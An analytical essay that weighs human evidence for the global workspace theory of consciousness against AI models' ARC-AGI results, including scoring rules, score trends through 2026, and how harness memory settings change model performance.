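*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) is the most direct test of whether people can combine operations unconsciously. Participants saw a digit, added or subtracted 2, and judged whether the result was larger or smaller than 5. Some of the four experiments measured response times for visible digits, while others used digits that participants could not consciously see. Participants could perform either operation alone on an unseen digit, but could not chain the two.

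Even with visible digits, the comparison began before the addition had finished, and at first it used the original digit. Given a 4, for example, the correct answer is "larger", because 4 + 2 = 6, but the comparison initially favoured "smaller". Sackur and Dehaene conclude that chaining is slow, effortful and dependent on conscious control.

An unseen digit can contribute to a calculation if the calculation has only one step. Van Opstal, de Lange and Dehaene (2011), in *Rapid parallel semantic processing of numbers without awareness*, asked people to estimate the sum or the average of four visible digits and compare it with a reference value. Four masked digits appeared first, and their combined size shifted the decision. People can apparently pool several unseen numbers at once. But Sackur and Dehaene did not find that people could use the unseen result of one operation in a second operation.

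The two-step task was only modestly new, since participants repeated it many times. They may also have failed because an unseen digit leaves a weak signal, which could fade before it can be used in the second step.

New problems often require people to hold back a habitual response, because the obvious response is often wrong. The psychologist Larry Jacoby devised the exclusion task to test this ability by asking people to avoid the response that a stimulus suggests. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey, in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008), used it with GY, a man with blindsight. A stimulus appeared in one of two places, and GY had to name the place where it was not. He could do this in the intact part of his visual field, but in his blind field he named the stimulus's actual location more often than chance would predict. The information influenced his answer, but he could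 not use it to choose the other location. GY is a single patient, but this kind of failure is easier to interpret than chance performance, which could reflect a weak signal.

Results from healthy people are more disputed. After a trial on which two sources of information conflict, people normally guard better against conflict on the next trial. According to Dehaene's summary, Wilfried Kunde found that people did this only if they had consciously perceived the first conflict, but that the extra control then also worked against unseen conflicts. Simon van Gaal later found that unseen stimuli could trigger some forms of control, including stopping a response and switching tasks. In his lecture course, Dehaene calls these effects "minuscule" and attributes them to a brief prefrontal response that falls short of ignition. Even if he is right, some control is unconscious, so conscious and unconscious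 control differ in degree, though by enough to matter in practice.

### Unconscious arithmetic and unconscious scenes

In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2012), Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues claimed that people can do multi-step arithmetic on numbers they never saw, which would contradict Sackur and Dehaene's conclusion. The team used continuous flash suppression to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and then asked participants to read a visible number aloud. Participants were slightly faster when the number was the answer, here 2. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition. The team also reported that hidden phrases with odd meanings entered awareness sooner than ordinary ones, as if people had understood them unconsciously.

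In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2018), Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data, allowing for random differences between the target numbers as well as between people. This left the evidence generally weak, with no statistical support for the claimed difference between subtraction and addition. They also noted that a replication by others had failed, and judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive. Hugh Rabagliati, Alexander Robertson and David Carmel tried to repeat and extend the work on phrases in ten large experiments, also published in 2018. They found no sign that people could understand a word or phrase without awareness, although features such as sentence length did have an effect.

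Later studies also cast doubt on a claim about pictures. Liad Mudrik and colleagues (2011) hid photographs from awareness, some of which showed an object that did not fit the scene, such as a chessboard going into an oven. These odd photographs reached awareness faster than ordinary ones, which suggested that people had related the object to its surroundings before they saw either. Moors and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found no conclusive evidence that people had done so. In 2018, Natalie Biderman and Mudrik retested a related result from masking experiments. They could not reproduce it, and their analysis favoured the view that people had not unconsciously integrated objects and scenes.

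The psychologist David Shanks explained in 2017 how such effects can arise without any unconscious ability. Researchers often test how well participants can identify the hidden stimulus, drop those who do better than chance, and look for an effect in the rest. But the test is noisy, so some partly aware people score at chance through bad luck. On a second test they would do better on average, a case of regression to the mean. These people remain in the group labelled unaware and could produce the whole effect.

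These failed replications remove some of the strongest evidence against the thesis, but they do little to establish it. They show that one method did not produce unconscious arithmetic, possibly because flash suppression weakens the signal too much. They did not test the narrower finding by Van Opstal and colleagues or the word-pair result by Thomas Reber and Henke.

### A direct test of the workspace theory

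The argument from human evidence so far rests on the assumption that the workspace theory is right about how conscious access works in the brain. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of that assumption, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how far a system forms a unified whole, and that its main seat is towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories within the consortium agreed on predictions in advance. The consortium used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people as they looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

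Both theories had successes and failures. As the workspace theory predicts, activity in part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing, and the frontal and early visual areas synchronised. But the theory also predicted a fresh ignition when the image disappeared, and this ignition was generally missing. The frontal cortex also carried little information about some features that people could see, such as which way a face was turned. This counts against the neural version of the theory as it stands, because Dehaene's lecture course lists a complete neural code for conscious contents in the workspace among the theory's main predictions. The consortium also did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

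The experiment did not involve new problems, since participants only looked at ordinary images and did a simple task. A workspace might help people solve problems even if ignition doesn't look as Dehaene expects, and Baars's version of the theory doesn't require a frontal code of that kind. But the experiment weakens arguments that infer a broadcast directly from prefrontal activity, including any based on the practice scans.

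### How strong a claim the data support

The weakest claim, that people usually recruit conscious processing and the front of the brain for new tasks, has good support. Brain scans from practice studies show this activity, and studies using magnetic pulses show that some of it helps people do the task. The evidence is stronger for effort and prefrontal involvement than for broadcast itself.

The evidence partly supports the claim that conscious access is necessary for handling new material, and the strength of that support depends on the task. People can detect a simple change without it. The evidence on learning is mixed, since people can learn regularities they cannot describe from material they see, but they usually need awareness to learn patterns that span several seconds. The evidence on problem-solving covers only some of its ingredients. People cannot chain two operations on an unseen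 digit, GY could not reverse his response to a stimulus he did not see, and unseen conflicts hardly affect control. Much of this evidence comes from Dehaene, Naccache and their collaborators, so independent replication would add more than another experiment from the same group.

Nobody has tested whether a person can solve a whole new problem without awareness of it, and existing methods probably can't test it. A puzzle takes minutes to solve, whereas masking hides a stimulus for only a fraction of a second, and people who never consciously receive the question may fail because they haven't taken it in. The nearest everyday case is incubation, when an answer occurs to someone who has put a problem aside. But that person has already studied the problem consciously, and the break may help only because a wrong approach has faded. The data therefore support a limited claim, that people need awareness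 to keep information available, pass a result from one step to the next and override a habit.

These experiments do not support the strongest claim, that conscious access is sufficient. In the local-global test, nearly half of the recordings from fully conscious patients showed no response to the global surprise, although experimenters had told the patients what to listen for. People who could see the digits clearly still began the second step of a two-step sum from the wrong number.

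## What the ARC-AGI tests measure and how scores have moved

The experiments on people used material that was new only in small ways, partly because masking leaves no time for a real puzzle. Tests of AI models can use less familiar problems. The best-known attempt to test models on new problems is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He later founded the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) with Mike Knoop, and the foundation has since added two more versions of the test.

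### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can write the solution into a program, or train the program on so many examples that little is left to work out. A program that beats every human at chess may be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If we hold the level of skill fixed and leave out some weights, his measure comes to

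intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

P stands for priors, what the system already had that helps with the task, and E for the relevant information it gained from experience. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the full solution that a learner could not get from the simplest rule that fits its training examples. If two systems each start with priors worth 0.2 and reach the same standard on a task with a GD of 0.5, the one that needed experience worth 0.3 scores 1.0 and the one that needed 0.8 scores 0.5.

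The tasks have to be unfamiliar because of how the formula works. If the training examples already contain the whole solution, GD and the score are both zero, however well the system performs. Chollet also wanted tasks that the system's developers had not anticipated, since otherwise a test may measure how clever the developers are. This standard of novelty is stricter than the one in the consciousness literature, which considers only the solver's own history.

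Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because he defines its terms using the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute whose tasks require very little prior knowledge, come with few examples, and all differ from one another.

### A small puzzle, solved by hand

Version 1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzle below is invented and much smaller than most. Each grid is a single row in which R is a red cell, G is a grey cell and a dot is an empty one.

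```
Example 1    . . R . G        →    . . . R G
Example 2    R . . . G        →    . . . R G
Example 3    G . . R .        →    G R . . .
Test         R . . G . R .    →    ?
```

After the first example, the rule might be that red moves one step to the right. In the second example red moves three steps, so that guess is wrong, but "red goes to the fourth cell" fits both. In the third example red ends up in the second cell, which rules this out too. One rule that fits all three examples is that red slides towards grey and stops when the two touch. The test grid has two red cells, which none of the examples had. If each is a separate object that follows the rule, the answer is `. . R G R . .`.

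Countless other rules fit the three examples, but people hardly consider them, because when a red cell disappears from one place and turns up in another, they see one object that has moved. ARC-AGI relies on this kind of basic knowledge, which Chollet calls Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology. The list in *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced version 2, includes object persistence, goal pursuit, counting and simple geometry. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world.

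The tests assume this knowledge and do not teach it, so a system with no concept of an object would fail them whether or not it had a broadcast.

### From puzzles to games

Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer reasoning. A version 2 puzzle might add a blue cell in the corner to signal that red cells now move away from grey ones, and require the solver to recolour the red cell that moved furthest. The solver has to interpret a symbol and apply several rules in order. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average on a version 1 task and about 300 seconds on a version 2 task.

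Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with a game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. For example, the keys might move the red cells, and touching grey might complete the level or take away a life. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

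The foundation tried to make the games differ from one another and from existing video games. Its designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Beyond the tutorial levels, random play should almost never win.

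Because developers could train on published tasks, the foundation scores models on tasks it keeps private. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. In version 2, by contrast, public tasks outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one. The semi-private games pass through the companies' servers, so the foundation accepts a small risk that they leak. It designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and to work differently.

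### What "100% for humans" means

ARC Prize often states that people solve 100% of its tasks. This means that at least one person has solved each task, and the typical person scores lower. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the original private tasks of version 1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved everything. For version 2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. At that stage, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the human panel cost about $17 a task, while a low-effort setting of OpenAI's o3 model cost about $200 a task and solved 4% of the tasks.

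The foundation tested candidate games for version 3 in San Francisco on 486 members of the public with no special training. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. For many games, six or more people did so. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

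A game that two people in ten can finish is solvable, but most players may still fail to finish it. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the version 3 measure, apparently on the easier public games. A model that scores in the fifties may do about as well as an ordinary person, though far below "human level" as ARC Prize defines it.

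### How version 3 turns play into a score

In version 3 a model has to finish levels, and to finish them in few actions. The foundation counts actions because they measure how much experience of the game a player needed, which brings the score close to Chollet's definition. Thinking costs nothing. For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions taken by the middle finisher among the testers who completed it. If the model took a actions, its score S for the level is

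S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and a model needs 40, the ratio is 0.5, and squaring it gives the model a score of 25%. In the foundation's example, a person needs 10 actions and the model 100, so the model scores 1%. Capping the ratio at 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. The foundation describes this as a maximum of 115% for a level, but the printed formula squares the 1.15 and so allows about 132%. The cap was 100% when the test came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

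Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If our model matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the next two and then gets stuck, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, despite finishing three of the five levels. The game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

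This scoring makes low results hard to interpret. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a level finished just before the cutoff earns about 4%. With 55 games of five levels each, a model could score 0.5% in total by playing the first level of four games as well as people do and completing no other levels, or by finishing the first two levels of 35 games just before the cutoff.

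Squaring also stretches the upper part of the scale. A model that finishes everything with twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs a quarter more actions than people gets 64%. This matters less in practice because the best models' scores mostly reflect how many levels they worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that these models show a nearly all-or-nothing pattern and generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

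### The scores

The table shows scores obtained under conditions as similar as the published results allow. The version 3 scores come from the semi-private games, run with ARC Prize's provider-neutral set-up, now called the Standard harness. This harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. A dash means that no comparable score is given.

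| Date | Model | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | not yet released |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | not yet released |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | – | 0.50% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.16% |
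| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | – |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | – |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize's review of 2025, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. ARC Prize lists the later version 2 scores on its results page. The version 3 scores are not perfectly comparable because the standard prompt changed. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's announcement that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5%, also describes the new prompt, which explicitly invites models to carry notes from one turn to the next. The 0.50% at launch came from the older wording, so some of the early rise may be due to the prompt, but the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is probably too large for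 the new wording to explain all of it.

Among the models released since October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on version 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%. The table omits these scores because the results page does not name the harness used. The same page gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the 99.9% that Astra achieved with a harness built around OpenAI's own memory features, rather than its 62.7% with the Standard harness. The newer scores may also come from a harness of that kind. They are good evidence that these models can solve nearly all the games in some set-up, but they don't show how much the models have improved since September under equal conditions.

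Many recent models lower on the results page still do badly on version 3. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November 2026, scores 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.82%, and an open version of Meta's Muse Spark scores 57.5% and 0.42%. Even GPT-5.6, in July, solved more than 90% of the version 2 puzzles but made almost no progress in the version 3 games. Being good at inferring a rule from examples evidently does not make a model good at finding out what a game is about.

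### How new the tests are

All three versions present new problems to the people tested, but to different degrees. In version 1 only the rule is new, and it consists of familiar ideas. At 30 seconds a task, some of the puzzles may require little more than looking carefully. In version 2 the combination of rules is new, which is close to what Dehaene and Naccache meant by combining mental operations in novel ways. Chaining the steps also resembles the two-step calculations that people could not do on a digit they never consciously saw.

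Version 3 matches the theory best. The player must remember what happened many moves ago, act without instructions, and abandon a first guess about how the game works when it stops working. All of these appear in some form on Dehaene and Naccache's list. The games also give far less feedback than the simulated workspace of 1998 received, and a player may make dozens of moves before learning that any were right.

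However, every version uses coloured grids and the same short list of basic ideas, and ARC Prize has published practice tasks for each. A person who has spent a weekend on the public puzzles will recognise sliding, mirroring and filling in as common moves, and models may have had far more practice. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that, according to OpenAI, an early version of o3 was trained on 75% of the version 1 dataset. By 2026 a static grid puzzle was a familiar type of exercise for any leading model, even if the particular puzzle was new.

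The version 3 scores from March 2026 probably come closest in the series to showing how a model handles its first encounter with a non-routine situation. The format was not entirely new, since ARC Prize had published three preview games in the summer of 2025. Each later score is a little less informative about novelty because developers have had longer to study the format, though the private games remain unpublished.

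### What the rise does to the premise

The argument that AI models lack a broadcast began from the claim that they fail on new problems. Supporters could have cited scores of 3.0% on version 2 in May 2025 and 0.50% on version 3 in March 2026. The version 2 score rose to 95.0% in sixteen months, and the version 3 score rose to 62.7% in a little over five. Anyone claiming that AI models fail on new problems now has to specify which models, which test and when.

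The low scores were also never a fair sample of how models handle new problems. ARC Prize (2025) says it chooses tasks that are relatively easy for humans yet hard or impossible for AI. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it will produce low scores at launch whatever models can do elsewhere. The scores show that models fail at some new problems, but not how common such problems are.

Before version 3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. But Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If people's advantage in new situations lay in learning from little experience, this result removes much of it for games of this type. The games are still a narrow sample. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world,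 and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

The scores still support a weaker premise, that models tend to fail when a new kind of test appears and catch up later. This pattern fits all three versions, though catching up on version 1 took about five years. But a missing mechanism doesn't explain the pattern well, because models that lacked something new problems require should keep failing until someone supplied it. Developers may have supplied it without our knowing, since they publish little about how their models work. Alternatively, the tests may have stopped being new, or machines may not need broadcast. The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

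A new test would show whether the strongest current models still fail on problems of a kind they haven't seen before. When version 3 came out, Knoop spoke of yearly releases up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize said it was still exploring what the next test should measure, and mentioned open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Its results page, which runs to 20 November 2026, has columns only for versions 1 to 3.

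## Failures that come from lost memory and the test set-up

ARC Prize records every move of a version 3 game, along with whatever reasoning the model returns, so it is possible to look for causes of failure that a score doesn't show. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

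The most common error was noticing what a move does without working out what the move is for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target at the top left of the screen. Opus had worked out by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. But it never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0%.

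Models also treated new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, whose solution involves key combinations, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It also scored 0%. The two models treated other games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted moves testing for features that those games have but the new ones lacked.

Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but it was good enough for that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on each target to fill it. In ar25, by contrast, Opus saw by move 4 that things moved in mirror image, and it cleared the first level. In the second level the mirror line itself can move, which Opus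 discovered at move 227. It then came to believe in rules that the game doesn't have, about punching holes and needing a flip, and ended with 0.15%.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect in ar25, but it kept reconsidering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is somewhat weaker because it did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize had to run it in a separate mode that prompts a model to describe what it is doing.

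Opus's failure in cd82 seems to be what a workspace theorist would expect from a machine without a broadcast, since Opus registered two facts but didn't combine them. A more mundane possibility is that Opus forgot its own thinking after every move, which would also fit GPT-5.5's habit of reopening questions it had already answered.

### What the model could carry from one move to the next

ARC Prize's analysis prompted OpenAI to examine its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

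The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most the last 42 screens. If the same limit applied when Opus played ar25, the screen from move 4 had dropped out of its view about 180 moves before it discovered the movable mirror line. To retain its early insight, it would have had to keep repeating it in its replies.

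OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's earlier private reasoning stayed in the conversation (retained reasoning) and a summary replaced the old part of the conversation when it got too long (compaction). Together, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

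OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings. But it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, and did not design them for this test. It also trained the model to work with access to its earlier reasoning.

### The same model on two harnesses

ARC Prize addressed this point when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and it now describes two harnesses. The provider-neutral Standard harness produced most of the scores in the previous section. At each move it sends the model the earlier screens and the model's own visible replies, but not its private reasoning, and it drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. Its prompt invites the model to include in its reply any notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools for managing a conversation. It sends back the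 private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and summarises old turns instead of dropping them. Its prompt does not invite the model to take notes.

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
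| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The one that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, and the Standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,100.

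In the bottom row, effort was set to none, so Astra should have produced little or no private reasoning for the adapter to retain. Most of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% therefore probably came from how the adapter handles old turns, or from something else in its format.

Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

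### Which losses do the damage

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested the effect of forgetting directly with short artificial tasks. A model saw a fact, went through some routine steps, and then had to pick the fact out of ten options. OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna got all 200 tasks right when it could see the whole history, but only 15 when it could see just the most recent turns, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. When it could look the fact up again, it did, and got all 200 right. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it declined to guess when the fact was gone. It got 0 right in that case and 200 when the fact was available.

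As Lencevicius acknowledges, it is unsurprising that a model cannot use a fact it can no longer see. The contrast is more useful because it separates harmful losses from harmless ones. In an ARC-AGI game, the current screen still shows where the pieces are, and a model can relearn what a key does by pressing it, though the extra moves lower its score. But the screen does not show which theories the model has ruled out, or why it was about to turn the bucket.

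Notes can preserve such things, but only if the model writes down the right ones. When Lencevicius added the Standard harness's invitation to take notes, gpt-6-luna's score on the lost facts rose from 7.5% to 28.5%. The fact was in its notes in only 21.5% of the tasks, but the model used it every time it was there. A player in an unfamiliar game also has difficulty choosing what to write down, because it doesn't yet know what will matter.

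Lencevicius then tested which parts of the set-up explained the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, including cd82, and changed one part at a time. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Set-up | When the record gets too long | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score | Score on cd82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | oldest turns dropped | yes | no | 9.2 | 6.9 |
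| Standard with summaries | summary replaces old turns | yes | no | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Summaries without notes | summary replaces old turns | no | no | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| Provider Adapter | summary replaces old turns | no | yes | 71.8 | 73.0 |

Summarising old turns closed 54 points of the 63-point gap between the two harnesses, although the model's private reasoning was still missing. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, and sending the reasoning back raised it by about 36. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other.

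These figures are rough. Each average rests on one run per game, and Lencevicius picked games on which the adapter was already known to help. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. For another set-up, he had to choose which of two runs to count, and his estimate of the share of the gap due to retained reasoning is 57% with one and 35% with the other. The evidence that the set-up as a whole has a large effect is much stronger than the evidence for how much each part contributes.

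If lost memory is the problem, the damage should grow as a game goes on and more of it drops out of view. In ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games, the Standard harness cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (the first two of each game) and 15 of the 26 it reached from the fourth level on. The adapter cleared 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 later ones. The adapter's lead in these counts is larger on the later levels, as expected, but Lencevicius warns that this largely restates where each run got stuck, and his analysis cannot show whether the advantage grows or stays constant.

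### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize started with a minimal harness because, as it argued in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness can contain a great deal of its designers' intelligence, which the test should not measure. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The foundation took this as evidence that the model could read the screens and make the moves, but that the human-designed strategy did not carry over to other games. It compared a proper test to one taken by a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

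When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it gave two further reasons. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so their results can be compared directly. It also provides everything needed to solve a game and lets the model decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage under those conditions.

The strong objection to special strategies does not apply to retained reasoning or compaction, which contain no information about the games. Chollet made the same distinction after OpenAI published its result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that different settings for different companies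 create a "potential parity issue".

The comparison with a person walking in also counts against the Standard harness. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next without deciding in advance which to keep. In this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions people played under. A test may reasonably require skill in deciding what to write down, but a low score may then reflect poor note-taking rather than an inability to work out new rules.

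ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one, which helps because the two kinds of score are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol played the public games and Opus the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has described the public games as easier than the others in one document and harder in another.

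### What identical weights rule out

Astra had the same weights on both harnesses, so a missing internal mechanism cannot explain why one run scored 37 points more than the other. Given a better record of its own past, the same network solved nearly all of the games. Its 62.7% on the other harness therefore does not show that it fails at some new games because it has no broadcast.

The difference between the harnesses doesn't explain why a model still fails on the better one. Even with both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Gaps in its training, too little search or a missing mechanism could all explain the remaining failures. Neither company reports an adapter run for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so we don't know how many of the errors in the 160 recordings would have disappeared. On cd82, the game where Opus failed to combine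 two facts, Lencevicius found that Gemini scored 6.9 with one harness and 73.0 with the other. This suggests the harness may have contributed to Opus's failure, but Gemini is a different model and may have failed for a different reason.

A defender of the workspace explanation can reply that the argument treats memory as separate from the mechanism. According to Dehaene and Naccache, keeping information active after its source has gone seems to require consciousness. A harness that sends a model's reasoning back to it does something similar from outside. On this view, the network lacks part of what conscious processing provides, the harness supplies it, and the gap between the scores with and without the harness measures how much it was needed. Identical weights don't refute this, because the claim is that the network alone is incomplete.

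The reply is partly convincing for retained reasoning, which carries a plan from one move to the next, but less so for compaction. In the human experiments that Dehaene and Naccache relied on, people had to hold information for a few seconds at most. A rule learned fifty moves ago belongs to long-term memory, which their theory treats as one of the systems that the workspace connects. While choosing a single move, the model also has access to the whole remaining record and everything it has written so far in that turn. The Standard harness removes material between moves, and a person with an intact workspace would also do badly at ar25 if they lost their train of thought after every move.

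Storing a record is also different from broadcasting it, because the network has to find the part of the returned text that is relevant to the current move and combine it with what is on the screen. In Lencevicius's set-ups the model even wrote the summaries that the harness returned, so it also determined what was kept.

If the defender is still right, the missing function was easy to supply. Goyal and Bengio expected that machines would need new assumptions built into their design to cope with changed conditions, but much of the improvement on these games came from settings that OpenAI already offered its customers, with no change to the network.

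## Gaps in training data as the explanation

Some failures remain even when the harness keeps a full record of a model's reasoning. The simplest explanation is incomplete training coverage, meaning that the training data lacked some of what the task needs.

If this explanation is right, success should depend on how close a task is to the training data, so models should fail more often on rarer variations of a familiar task. Training on more examples of a type of task should also fix failures of that type, without any change to the network's architecture.

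Testing these predictions requires measuring how close a task is to the training data without relying on the model's score. If we assume that the data covers every task a model solves and none that it fails, no result can count against the explanation. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers use indirect methods, such as changing a single rule in a task that models do well.

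### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four language models on familiar and altered versions of 11 tasks. The altered tasks included adding in number bases other than ten, running programs in an imaginary version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The general method for each task stays the same, so a model that has learned it should do about as well on both versions.

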